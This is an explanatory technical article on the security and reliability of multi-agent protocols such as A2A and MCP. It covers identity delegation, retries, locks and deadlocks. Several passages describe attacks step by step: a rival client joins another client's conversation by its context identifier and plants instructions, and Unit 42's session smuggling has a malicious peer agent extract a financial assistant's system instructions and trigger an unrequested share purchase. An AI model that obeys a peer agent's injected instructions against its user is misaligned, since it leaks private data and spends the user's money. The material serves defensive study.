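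In the tests, no attack succeeded while the attacker controlled fewer than half the routes, which Lun and colleagues say follows from the design. This protection depends on the routes being independent, which they didn't test, since all five led through the same backend. If one company runs three of the gateways, or three gateways rent the same servers, a single break-in is enough to defeat it. MIRROR also doesn't protect confidentiality, because three intermediaries see the full message instead of one. Lun and colleagues didn't compare it with signatures. It added far less overhead than having an LLM judge inspect every message, which multiplied token use by 35 in one test and blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs in another.

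A team with one broker would probably do better to sign its messages and manage a few keys. A larger system could first protect the links where false messages do the most damage, and the method in *MESA* (2026) could help find them. It runs a workflow normally, then reruns it once for each link, replacing that link's messages with plausible but false ones.

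## Shared sessions and borrowed authority

Encryption and logins can establish who sent a message, but not which data the sender may see or whose permission an agent uses when it acts on the message. For example, a travel agency's agent may serve hundreds of companies that have all logged in correctly, or a task may pass through several agents before one of them needs access to the user's email. In both cases, a participant with a valid login can do harm without stealing a key or breaking into a connection.

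### How A2ABreak searched for weaknesses

A2ABreak, the September 2026 study in which Lotfi and colleagues found the unattested skills and the concurrent-access race, covers only weaknesses of this kind. It assumes that everyone, including the attacker, has logged in, follows every requirement and recommendation in version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification, and turns on every optional safeguard. The study counted a weakness only if it broke one of the specification's stated security goals and no rule in the specification prevented it.

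The search had three stages, with human checks in between. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the specification into 929 statements and checked them against the original text. Next, Claude Opus 4.6 used the 283 statements about states and changes to build a finite-state machine, a map of the conditions an interaction can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For example, a task can go from "working" to "authorization required" and back. The map has 37 states and 76 transitions. Finally, Opus searched the map for sensitive steps without a check, and tried to refute each attack it proposed by looking for a rule that would prevent it.

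Five searches produced 17 candidates. The automatic check rejected one. Three of the researchers then reviewed the other 16 by hand, confirmed 11, found one duplicate and threw out four because an existing rule already prevented the attack. That makes 11 of 15 distinct candidates, a precision of 73.3%. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of all real weaknesses that the search found:

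F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

With *P* at 73.3%, the score is 84.6% only if *R* is 100%, that is, if the search missed nothing. Nobody has checked this. On 14 older protocols with known state machines, the same method recovered 210 of 297 transitions, so the map of A2A may have gaps too.

The map seems to have helped. When Lotfi and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked for attacks, it proposed nine in two runs, and all nine failed the same check. A newer model might need less help.

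Two of the 11 weaknesses concern Agent Cards, one concerns the start of a conversation, four concern running tasks, and four concern paused tasks. Lotfi and colleagues explain three in detail: the unattested skills and the two described below. They also checked the latter two with formal models, one in Alloy and one in TLA+, a language for describing systems that a program can check exhaustively. Again they found a counterexample under A2A's current rules but none with their proposed fix. They give only a name, a category of harm and the relevant parts of the specification for the other eight. They report no attacks on live agents, so the results show what the specification permits, not how many deployed agents are vulnerable.

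### Joining another client's conversation

A2A groups related tasks and messages under a context identifier. An agent can keep a conversation's history under this identifier, so a returning customer can ask for "the same hotel as last time".

Suppose a travel agency's agent has spent the morning arranging a trip for a law firm, in a conversation with the identifier `ctx-19`. A rival firm, also a customer of the agency, has learned the identifier. It can then do the following:

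1. Log in to the agency's agent with its own account.
2. Send a message that names `ctx-19` but no task: "Book us the same hotel on the same dates."
3. Wait while the agent starts a new task in that conversation and its model reads the law firm's history together with the request.
4. Receive an answer with the law firm's hotel and dates.

The specification explicitly lets clients start a new task in an existing context. An agent must reject a message whose task and context don't match, but this message names no existing task. The attack can also corrupt the law firm's results. If the rival adds that all future bookings should be at the airport, the instruction stays in the history, and the agent may follow it the next time the law firm writes.

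The rival needs the identifier and can't guess one that the agent generates at random, but the specification doesn't treat it as a secret. Ghumare recommends that operators label their trace records with task and context identifiers, which is sensible for debugging but reveals the identifiers to anyone who can read the traces. He also warns that knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to get access to the task.

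It is debatable whether an agent that allows this attack complies with the specification, which requires an authorization check on every request. Lotfi and colleagues read the detailed rules as covering only tasks, but the specification also mentions "other resources", which could include contexts. However, each agent can define its own authorization model, so an agent whose model has no rule about contexts still seems to comply. To remove the doubt, Lotfi and colleagues propose tying each context to the client that created it and requiring agents to reject other clients unless the owner has agreed to share.

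The A2A project had already dealt with a similar report. In March 2026, the developer amit-raut pointed out in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* that the project's Python software development kit (SDK) accepted context identifiers without checking who owned them. The developer proposed an optional check that would record the first client to use a context as its owner. A project contributor replied that the protocol doesn't tie a context to a single user, and that the agent's developer decides who may use it. In April, a project member added that the SDK itself stores nothing under context identifiers and gives the agent's code the caller's identity so the code can do the check.

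This is a reasonable division of work, since colleagues may want to share a conversation. But the same member fixed "a few bad patterns" in the project's sample code, which suggests that developers can easily leave the check out. The check is also easy to get wrong. The proposed version kept its list of owners in memory, and an automated reviewer noted that someone could therefore take over a context after the server restarts.

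Lotfi and colleagues reported to the maintainers the context weakness and the loss of identity described below, and proposed fixes. They say that A2A's steering committee has responded and is working with them on the specification. The committee doesn't seem to have published its own position.

The official Java kit has fixed a similar flaw in how it handles tasks. A message can refer to earlier tasks, and according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released*, the kit used to load them without checking whether the sender was allowed to read them. Since August 2026, it has checked permissions when the developer has set up task authorization; otherwise, it allows every read. The release notes mention no ownership check for contexts.

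### Losing the user's identity along the way

Suppose Maya asks her company's assistant, agent A, to file her travel expenses. A delegates the job to an outside expenses service, agent B. B delegates the search for receipts to agent C, which needs access to Maya's mailbox.

A2A messages don't carry the user's identity. Each agent logs in to the next with its own credentials, so B can identify A as the sender of the task, but C can identify only B. C now sets its task to "authorization required" and describes what it needs. B and then A pass the request on by setting their own tasks to the same state, and A prompts Maya for access to her mailbox.

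To Maya, the request seems to come from A. The explanation may mention C, but it is ordinary text that B could have rewritten, and B could even have invented the request without involving C. If Maya goes to her mail provider to approve the request, A2A gives the provider no information about the chain either. Lotfi and colleagues note that a malicious B could also keep any credentials that pass through it and reuse them later.

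A2A's main protection is a recommendation to send credentials directly to the agent that needs them, over a separate secure channel. Ghumare explains that if agents pass credentials along the chain instead, every agent on the way can read them. If agents do this anyway, the specification recommends making the credentials usable only by the agent that requested them. Lotfi and colleagues object that the protocol never identifies that agent, so Maya's provider can't know whose key to tie the credentials to.

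Ghumare describes a rule, added to the specification by August 2026, that an agent must not treat the "authorization required" state itself as permission to do anything. The rule also bars the agent from assuming that a credential it received during one interruption covers later messages on the same task.

Lotfi and colleagues list two weaknesses relevant to this section but don't explain them. They class one of these, "Auth Scope Amplification", as a way to gain extra privileges through authorization requests. Perhaps they mean that C could get permission to look for receipts and then read the rest of Maya's mail.

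"SSE Post-Revocation Leakage" concerns streams, in which a server keeps an HTTP connection open to send updates. A2A requires agents to authenticate every incoming request, but a stream is one request that can last for hours. A client that opened a stream at 10:00 and lost its access at 10:05 might keep receiving updates. The Java kit now lets a server close all of a task's streams on demand. The server could do this whenever it revokes someone's access, and the remaining clients would have to reconnect and authenticate again.

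### Instructions in the middle of a genuine session

A peer that is authorized to take part in a session can also misuse the session. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A financial assistant with access to a user's investments and a tool for buying shares delegated market questions over A2A to a malicious research assistant.

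In the first demonstration, the user looked at their portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions before answering. In replying, the financial assistant gradually gave away its system instructions, a description of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. The assistant's log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer, but an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news.

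In the second demonstration, the research assistant sent "additional processing requirements" along with its work. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, for example from the first attack.

These are two staged cases without success rates, and current models may be harder to fool. Palo Alto Networks says it has not seen the attack in the wild and that the attack doesn't reveal a flaw in A2A itself. A2A lets an agent ask for more information during a task because honest agents need to, as when the travel agency's agent asks which room to book. Palo Alto Networks considers the attack more dangerous than a single planted document because a malicious agent can read each reply and adapt its next message.

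Authentication would not have prevented either attack, because the financial assistant had meant to contact the research assistant. The research assistant's messages could have passed every check that the shop's software made on the signed refund, and the model would still have had to decide whether to follow the instructions in them.

Palo Alto Networks recommends four safeguards:

- **Separate confirmation.** Before a sensitive action, the software pauses and asks the user through a fixed dialog or a phone notification that the model can't influence. This would have stopped the share purchase, though probably not the leak, because answering a question doesn't look like a sensitive action.
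- **A check on the topic.** The software records the purpose of the original request and ends the session if the peer's messages stray from it. An order to buy shares would stand out in a conversation about news. "Which companies does the customer own, so I can pick relevant stories?" would not, and Palo Alto Networks gives no measurements of how well such checks work.
- **Signed Agent Cards.** These prevent impersonation and help to trace an attacker, but the company acknowledges that they don't stop a trusted agent from being subverted.
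- **Visible activity.** Showing users the tool calls and the messages from other agents gives them a chance to notice something odd, if they are watching.

An operator could also have a separate subagent talk to the research assistant. If that subagent had only the question about the news, it couldn't reveal the portfolio or buy shares. Its report could still contain false news or planted instructions, so the financial assistant shouldn't be able to trade on it without confirmation.

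### The confused deputy

The share purchase is an example of a security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with more authority than its user is tricked into misusing that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with a case from a commercial computer service. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

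The compiler used its own authority to write the statistics and should have used the user's authority to write the debugging output, but the operating system couldn't distinguish the two. One solution is for the user to hand over a permission together with the file name. The compiler then uses only that permission to open the file, so the attempt fails if the user isn't allowed to write to it.

The financial assistant was in the same position as the compiler. The research assistant was not allowed to buy shares, so it got the financial assistant, which had permission, to buy them. If a brokerage checks only whether the financial assistant is allowed to trade, the purchase will pass the check.

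Hardy's solution is harder to apply to an LLM agent. The compiler's programmer knows that the user supplies the debugging file's name. An LLM receives the user's request and the peer's messages in one context, and the software around it can't reliably determine which of them led to a purchase. It is safer to reduce the agent's authority before it reads anything from outside. For example, while the financial assistant handles a news request, its software could withhold permission to trade, so any purchase would fail whatever the research assistant writes.

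Restricting the research assistant's own permissions would not have been enough, because the research assistant never placed an order. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) warns that an agent given a broad credential for narrow work "authenticates perfectly" and can still reach far more than it needs.

### Repairing Maya's chain

Lotfi and colleagues propose using three existing OAuth extensions to carry the user's identity through the chain. Suppose Maya's company, the two outside agents and her mail service all trust the same authorization server, which issues access tokens. Under the first extension, token exchange, an agent gives the server the token it received, proves its own identity, and gets a new token for the next step.

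| Token for | User | Acting agents, latest first | Accepted only by | Permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to call B | Maya | A | B | File the March expenses |
| B to call C | Maya | B, A | C | Find the March receipts |
| C to call the mail service | Maya | C, B, A | Mail service | Read messages in the "Receipts" folder |

Token exchange shows who is acting for whom. When C requests the last token, the server can show Maya a page saying that the receipts agent is requesting permission to read one folder on behalf of the expenses service. B can't invent C or impersonate A, because each agent must authenticate to the server. The standard treats earlier agents on the list as information only, and the mail service may consider only Maya and the current agent, C, when deciding whether to allow access. So if the company doesn't want B in the chain, its authorization server has to refuse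 the exchange.

The second extension limits a token to one recipient. Without this limit, B could take the token it received from A and try it at the mail service, the payroll system or any other service that trusts the server. The limit prevents this only if each of those services checks who the token is for and rejects one meant for B.

A thief may still copy C's mail token, for example from a log, and send it to the mail service, its intended recipient. Proof of possession prevents this by tying the token to a key. DPoP, the third extension, requires C's software to sign a short statement for every request, with the request's method and address, the time and a one-time identifier. The token contains a fingerprint of C's public key, so the thief would also need C's private key. Mutual TLS can do the same if the token contains a fingerprint of C's certificate, because the mail service then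 accepts the token only on a connection that C has opened with that certificate.

DPoP is often more convenient when a gateway decrypts the traffic before it reaches the service. But its signature doesn't cover the body of a request, so it can't replace the signature on a message such as the refund.

None of this prevents C from misusing what it is allowed to read. Suppose a receipt in Maya's mailbox contains a planted instruction to send all receipts to a stranger. The token lets C read the receipts, and the mail service can't control what C does with them. The narrow permission still limits the damage, because C can't open Maya's other folders or send mail in her name.

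Lotfi and colleagues want A2A itself to define how participants pass the token, because the protection works only if every participant enforces it. If B forwards its work to C without exchanging the token, C can again identify only B.

### Delegation without a central server

The company and its suppliers may not have an authorization server that they all trust. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which agents can pass on limited permissions without asking a server. The permissions are held in a token, which is a chain of signed blocks. The first block records who started the job, what the agents may do, how much they may spend, how often they may delegate and when the permission ends. Each agent that delegates adds a block, which can only tighten these limits.

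In Prakash's example, a user's system allows an orchestrator to search and to send email, with a budget of $5 and a limit of 30 minutes. The orchestrator adds a block that lets a research agent search but not send email, with a budget of $1. The research agent sends the whole chain to a search server, which verifies the signatures and checks the request against every block. When the research agent finishes, it can add a last block with its costs and a hash of the result.

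The budget caps each token's spending but not the combined total. Prakash says that the server checking a token doesn't add up what agents have spent, so an orchestrator with $5 could give ten subagents $1 each, and all ten tokens would be valid. To keep the total within $5, other software has to keep a shared count, which has the usual problems of concurrent updates.

AIP is fast. In a delegation with two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. Prakash ran these tests on one computer, so they leave out network delays, but the added time would probably still be small compared with the model's response time.

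The security results are less informative. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while ordinary signed tokens rejected four of the six kinds. The other two broke rules that ordinary tokens don't have: AIP's limit on the number of delegations and its requirement for a note on the purpose of each one. The note only has to contain some text, so a dishonest agent can write anything. Because the software makes the same decision each time, repeating an attack 100 times adds little evidence.

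Prakash also acknowledges several gaps in AIP. A stolen token works until it expires unless something else protects it, and AIP has no working way to revoke one early, so he recommends lifetimes under an hour. AIP also can't prevent misuse within the permitted limits, and the final block contains only what the agent reports about itself.

He overstates part of his case against the alternatives. He writes that OAuth token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but the standard has an optional field for this, which is where Maya's tokens list the acting agents. He also cites a 2025 scan in which none of about 2,000 MCP servers required authentication, whereas Zhou and colleagues found in 2026 that nearly 60% did. His stronger argument is that agents can't narrow an OAuth token themselves and have to request a narrower one from a server each time.

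### Drafts at the IETF and work at NIST

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received many proposals for agents. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and a draft is not a standard. These four tackle different parts of the problem:

| Draft | What it would add |
| --- | --- |
| AI-Auth | A general model of how agents authenticate and get permission |
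| Transaction Tokens for A2A | A2A details in a token that carries the user's identity from service to service |
| AAuth | An identity that an agent can use with services it has never registered with |
| CAAM | A permission check after an agent has been found and before it may act |

In its July version, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) treats another agent as a tool that an agent may call. The same checks could then apply to agents and other tools, which would suit C because it receives a task and calls the mail service.

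The IETF draft on Transaction Tokens comes closest to fixing the loss of Maya's identity. These tokens already carry a user's identity through a series of services, and the draft would add information about the A2A task. According to Prakash, though, they work only within a single trust domain, such as one company, and don't narrow permissions along the way. They would suit a chain of internal agents better than one that includes an outside expenses service.

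IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) starts from the fact that an OAuth client has a separate identity at every service, so the identifier it uses at Google isn't valid at GitHub. This worked when developers registered their programs by hand, but agents may contact services that their developers have never heard of.

IETF's *Contextual Agent Authorization Mesh (CAAM)* (2026) places a separate program beside each agent to decide whether the agent may call a tool or delegate. Such a program could have refused the share purchase, because the permission for the task covered only news, but it would have needed an accurate record of what the task was for.

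The US standards agency NIST has focused on applying existing identity standards. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a possible project to show how these standards could be used to identify AI agents and control what they may do.

Companies can protect a chain like Maya's without waiting for the drafts. Token exchange and single-recipient tokens have been standards since 2020, and DPoP since 2023. The companies still have to agree on which authorization servers to trust and where to put the tokens in their A2A requests.

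## Retries, expired locks and agents that wait forever

Proof of identity doesn't help when a reply never arrives. Suppose the shop's orchestrator sends its refunds agent the signed request to refund £40 for order 1182, and two minutes later it has received no reply.

| What happened | Does the customer have the £40? | Effect of a second request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request never arrived | No | Pays the customer |
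| The agent crashed before paying | No | Pays the customer |
| The agent is still reasoning | Not yet | May pay twice |
| The agent paid and then crashed | Yes | Pays twice |
| The agent paid, but its reply got lost | Yes | Pays twice |

The orchestrator can't tell these cases apart. The third is rare with conventional programs but common with agents. In Khan's experiments with shared text, a two-minute limit would have expired during more than half the inferences even though nothing was wrong.

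### At most once or at least once

A sender that never repeats a message gives at-most-once delivery, in which the message takes effect once or not at all. A sender that repeats the message until it gets an acknowledgement gives at-least-once delivery. If 1% of requests and 1% of replies are lost independently, at-most-once delivery leaves about 100 of 10,000 customers without their refunds. At-least-once delivery gets a refund to every customer, but about 100 of them are paid twice or more.

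More acknowledgements don't solve this, because the sender of the last one can't know whether it arrived. The usual solution is to deliver each message at least once and make repeats harmless.

Some operations are already safe to repeat. Lyu and colleagues distinguish blind writes, which set a value regardless of its previous value, from writes that build on the existing state. Restoring a deployment's image twice does no harm, but sending a "create" request twice can produce two entries. Even a blind write is safe to repeat only if nobody else has written in the meantime. If an agent sets an image to version 2, gets no reply, and tries again after another agent has moved it to version 3, the retry undoes the other agent's change, so this kind of retry needs a version check too.

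### Storing an identifier with the effect

A refund isn't safe to repeat, so the request needs an operation identifier that stays the same across retries. Suppose the refund is store credit, which the shop keeps in its own database:

1. Before the first attempt, the orchestrator's software generates a random identifier, `op-7c2e…`, and saves it with the task.
2. The refunds agent's model decides what to do, and then the software around it opens a database transaction.
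3. The software inserts the identifier into a table that allows each identifier only once.
4. If the identifier is already there, the software returns the stored result and stops.
5. Otherwise it adds £40 to the customer's credit, stores the result next to the identifier, and commits everything together.

If one transaction saves both the identifier and the credit, a crash before the commit leaves neither in the database, and a retry starts over. If the agent crashes after the commit, the database has both, and a retry gets the stored result. With two separate transactions, the agent could crash between them. If the identifier was saved first, the customer could go unpaid while every retry reports success. If the credit was added first, a retry could pay the customer twice.

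A refund to a bank card takes effect outside the shop's database, so a database transaction can't cover it. Many payment services accept an operation identifier and check whether they have already processed it. If a service doesn't, the software can check whether the refund exists before retrying. An ordinary email server usually offers neither option, so the operator has to risk sending either no email or two.

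The shop must keep operation identifiers for as long as a retry might come, which can be much longer than the five minutes it keeps nonces. At 50 requests a second, a week's worth is about 30 million identifiers, or roughly half a gigabyte at 16 bytes each, plus the stored results. Copies of the agent must share the table of identifiers and results, as they do the store of nonces. With the July release of the Model Context Protocol, any copy of a server can answer any request without shared storage for the protocol's own state, but a refund tool still needs the table.

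### When the model rewords its request

A hash of the request's text works as the identifier if software resends the same bytes. Often, though, the timeout goes back to the model as an error message, and the model writes a new request. The first might be "Refund £40 for order 1182 to the customer's card" and the second "Please return £40 to the card used for order 1182". The hashes differ, so the customer gets £80. Structured requests have the same problem if the model writes "40" the first time and "40.00" the second, or rewords the reason field.

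The hash can also mistake two separate requests for one. If a customer returns two identical lamps from one order, the shop owes two refunds of £40. The two requests may have exactly the same text, and then the shop pays only one.

Generating a random identifier for each tool call doesn't help either, because the model's second attempt is a new call and gets a new one. The software should instead retry the call itself, with the same identifier, and return to the model only when it knows the outcome. If the orchestrator gives up on a subagent and starts another, the replacement also needs the original identifier, so the orchestrator should assign it when it delegates the refund. Software should then pass it along, since a model that miscopies version numbers might also miscopy identifiers.

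A retry may also arrive with the same identifier but a different amount, perhaps because the model has recalculated the refund. The refunds agent should then report a conflict, since returning the old result would hide the change. It can detect the mismatch by storing the amount and order number with the identifier.

Durable-execution engines solve part of the problem by recording the output of each step and, after a crash, replaying the record instead of calling the model again. Khan uses this replay to justify treating model outputs as fixed in his analysis of the four anomalies. A crash can still happen after a payment but before the engine records it, so the payment still needs an identifier.

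### Honest retries and hostile replays

Nonces and operation identifiers look alike, but a nonce has to change with every message and an operation identifier has to stay the same across retries.

| What arrives | Signature | Nonce | Operation identifier | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An honest retry | Valid | New | Known | Return the stored result |
| A copy sent by an outsider | Valid | Known | Known | Reject |
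| A second genuine refund | Valid | New | New | Pay |
| A forged request | Invalid | Any | Any | Reject without looking up the identifier |

Without the identifier, a legitimate retry passes every security check and the customer gets a second £40, because the signature shows only that the orchestrator sent both requests. The orchestrator also has to sign each retry with a new timestamp and nonce. Otherwise the agent will reject it as a replay, and the orchestrator still won't know whether the first attempt worked.

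An operation identifier doesn't prove who sent a request, because anyone who has seen it in a log can copy it. If the agent looked up identifiers before checking signatures, an outsider could read the stored result of somebody else's refund. A dishonest client with a valid login could do the same, or use an identifier first so that the real refund looks like a duplicate. So the table should store the sender with each identifier, and the agent should match both.

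### Lost replies in A2A and MCP

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows but does not require receiving agents to detect duplicate messages, using an identifier that the sender creates for each message. The list of capabilities on an Agent Card has no standard entry for duplicate detection, so a client has to find out some other way whether an agent does it before relying on it.

By default, a request to an A2A agent also stays open until the task finishes or pauses for input. The agent generates the task's identifier, so if the connection breaks before the reply, the client may not have the identifier. The client can instead ask for an immediate reply, which leaves much less time for the connection to break first. If that reply is lost, the client can look for the missing task in a list of its recent tasks before resending the request.

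MCP has a similar problem with long-running tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension in which the server may answer a call with a handle that the client uses to request the result later. TinyFish's *MCP's new tasks primitive formalizes the handoff problem*, a newsletter article about an earlier, experimental version, reports that production use revealed a flaw: a client that loses the first response can't retry without risking a duplicate. The current extension probably still has this weakness, because the server still issues the handle and, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the method for listing tasks no longer exists.

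MCP also repeats some calls by design. If a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server returns a question, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A tool that reserves a hotel room before requesting confirmation could therefore reserve two. The tool should request confirmation first, or return a handle to the first reservation.

Over HTTP, the Model Context Protocol requires a server to treat a client's disconnection as a cancellation of the request, whereas in A2A a task continues when the client's stream closes. An orchestrator that loses both connections at once may therefore have one job stopping and another still running. It can't infer from either rule whether either job has already sent a payment.

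### Results sent in pieces

An A2A agent can send a long result in chunks. Each chunk names the result it belongs to and has two flags, one for adding it to the earlier chunks and one for marking the last. Google Cloud lists no field for a chunk's number, the total length or a hash of the whole. Suppose an agent sends an instruction in three chunks:

1. "Delete the test accounts"
2. " except the five that staff use"
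3. ". Keep a backup."

Without the second chunk, the text is still a complete instruction, and the last chunk arrives with the correct flag.

Lotfi and colleagues include an "Artifact Chunk Integrity Gap" in their list of eleven weaknesses and class it as tampering. They don't describe an attack, but they cite the specification's sections on result updates and on subscribing to a running task. A client can also lose or repeat chunks by accident when it reconnects. It first receives the task's current state, and the error can occur if it adds new chunks to its old copy instead of to that state.

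Webhooks make repeats more likely because each update is a separate HTTP request. If the client stores a chunk but its acknowledgement is lost, the agent may send the chunk again. The specification recommends that clients handle duplicates safely, but without chunk numbers a client can't distinguish a repeat from a new chunk with the same content. Chunks can also go missing, because the agent only has to attempt each delivery once, and even a failed attempt counts. This rule is weaker than at-least-once delivery, which requires each chunk to arrive.

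When the last chunk arrives, the client can fetch the finished result in one piece and discard the copy it assembled. If a relay might drop a chunk, the two sides can also agree to put chunk numbers and a signed hash of the whole result in the metadata.

### A lock that expires during inference

A lock can also fail because of timing. If an agent crashed while holding a lock, the others would wait forever, so many systems give locks a time limit. Suppose two subagents edit a shop's price list under a lock that lasts 60 seconds. Subagent A has to take 10% off the price of a lamp that costs £50, and subagent B has to add a £5 supplier charge to it. The lock service gives each new holder a fencing number higher than the previous one.

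| Time | What happens | Price in storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | A gets the lock with number 33 and reads the list | £50 |
| 5 s | A's model starts to work out the new list | £50 |
| 60 s | The lock expires while the model is still generating | £50 |
| 62 s | B gets the lock with number 34 and reads the list | £50 |
| 80 s | B saves its list and releases the lock | £55 |
| 136 s | A finishes and saves its list | £45 without fencing, £55 with it |

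Without fencing, A's late write erases the supplier's charge. With fencing, every request to storage includes the agent's number. Storage remembers the highest number it has seen, *h*, and accepts a request with number *n* only if

*n* ≥ *h*, after which it sets *h* = *n*.

At 136 seconds, *h* is 34 and A's number is 33, so storage rejects the write. A can then get the lock again, read £55 and calculate £49.50.

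Storage has to apply the rule to reads as well as writes. If it applied the rule only to writes, *h* would still be 32 or lower at 70 seconds, when both agents have read the list but neither has saved it. Storage would accept a write from A at that moment, and B would overwrite it ten seconds later. The comparison and the write also have to be atomic.

Even if A checks the time before it saves, the lock could expire between the check and the arrival of the write, which is another time-of-check to time-of-use race. A longer limit makes expiry rarer, but the other agents wait longer after a crash. The software around the model can instead renew the lock every 20 seconds or so during inference. But renewals stop if the machine freezes or loses its connection, so fencing is still useful.

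In this example, a version check would also have caught the late write, because the list had changed since A read it. A fencing number covers everything the lock protects. If A's late action were to create a new discount file, there would be no earlier version to compare, but storage could still refuse the request because it carried number 33. Fencing works only where the receiving system compares the numbers, which an ordinary email server doesn't do.

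### Circular delegation and tasks that never resume

Agents can also wait forever when no lock is involved. Suppose a booking agent, A, delegates paying a hotel deposit to a payments agent, B. B pays only for confirmed bookings, so it delegates the confirmation back to A. A confirms a booking only after the deposit has gone through. Both agents are following their rules, but neither task will ever finish because each depends on the other.

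Lotfi and colleagues list "Circular Delegation Deadlock" as a denial-of-service weakness. They give no worked example, but one of the sections they cite allows a client to ask another agent to settle an authorization request. If that agent depends on the one waiting for authorization, the result is this kind of deadlock.

In a deadlock under two-phase locking, the database can detect the whole cycle and restart one of the agents. Here A and B may belong to different companies, and in a longer loop each participant may see only its neighbours. Some loops keep running instead of getting stuck. If A treats each request as a new job, A and B may keep delegating to each other, creating a new task and using more tokens each time.

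A task can also stall because nobody answers. A2A has two interrupted states, one for missing input and one for missing authorization, and Lotfi and colleagues list the lack of a timeout from them as another weakness. The user may be on holiday, or the client may have crashed. An attacker can exploit this by starting tasks that need input and never replying. At one such task a second, the agent has 86,400 open after a day, and the number keeps growing. If each task expires after an hour, the number levels off at

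1 per second × 3,600 seconds = 3,600.

A task needs a limit on its total duration as well as on each pause. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a task can alternate between working and waiting without bound, so a client could restart the clock with a useless answer every 59 minutes. Similarly, under the Model Context Protocol, a progress report may reset a request's timeout, but a maximum should still apply.

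### Deadlines, depth limits and cancellation

A deadline works best if every agent in the chain receives it. Suppose a user needs a result by 14:10. The orchestrator can give B until 14:09, and B can give C until 14:08, so the orchestrator and B each have a minute to react if the next agent fails. If each agent sets its own five-minute limit instead, the orchestrator may give up on B and start a replacement while C is still working on B's request.

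Retries at different layers multiply. If three layers of agents each try three times, the last service in the chain can get 3³ = 27 requests for one job. It is usually better to let only one layer retry.

A2A messages have no standard field for a deadline, so companies have to agree on one in the metadata. A deadline set as a clock time requires reasonably accurate clocks. Sending the time remaining, such as "eight minutes left", avoids this but doesn't count the time a message spends in a queue. A deadline can also stop an agent between two steps that belong together, such as cancelling an old booking and making a new one. If somebody approves a payment a minute after the task expires, the agent has to start again.

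Depth limits, such as Claude Code's three layers of subagents, stop chains that keep growing. They wouldn't free the booking and payments agents, whose loop is only two delegations long. Those agents need a deadline, or a list of the agents already in the chain, so that A can tell when a request has come back to it. Refusing every such request would also block legitimate work, such as B asking A for the hotel's address, so the list should include the job as well as the agent. A list like this reveals a company's suppliers to one another, and a careless or dishonest agent can leave entries out. A depth count is also unreliable across companies, because any agent can reset it.

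A cancellation request can reach an agent too late to stop it. A2A doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed, although a client can safely repeat the request. The official C# kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes cancellation as cooperative. The kit signals the tool, and the tool's code has to respond. If the refunds agent sends a payment just before the signal arrives, the £40 has been paid whatever the task's final state. The orchestrator should therefore look up the operation identifier before it tells the customer that no refund has been made.

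A2A's cancellation rules don't require an agent to cancel work it has delegated. Suppose B has delegated work to C. If the orchestrator cancels B and B simply stops, C may still make a purchase that nobody wants any more. B has to pass the cancellation on, then run any compensating actions for what it has already done. Those actions need their own time allowance, and the same cancellation must not stop them, or B could leave a hotel room booked for a cancelled trip.
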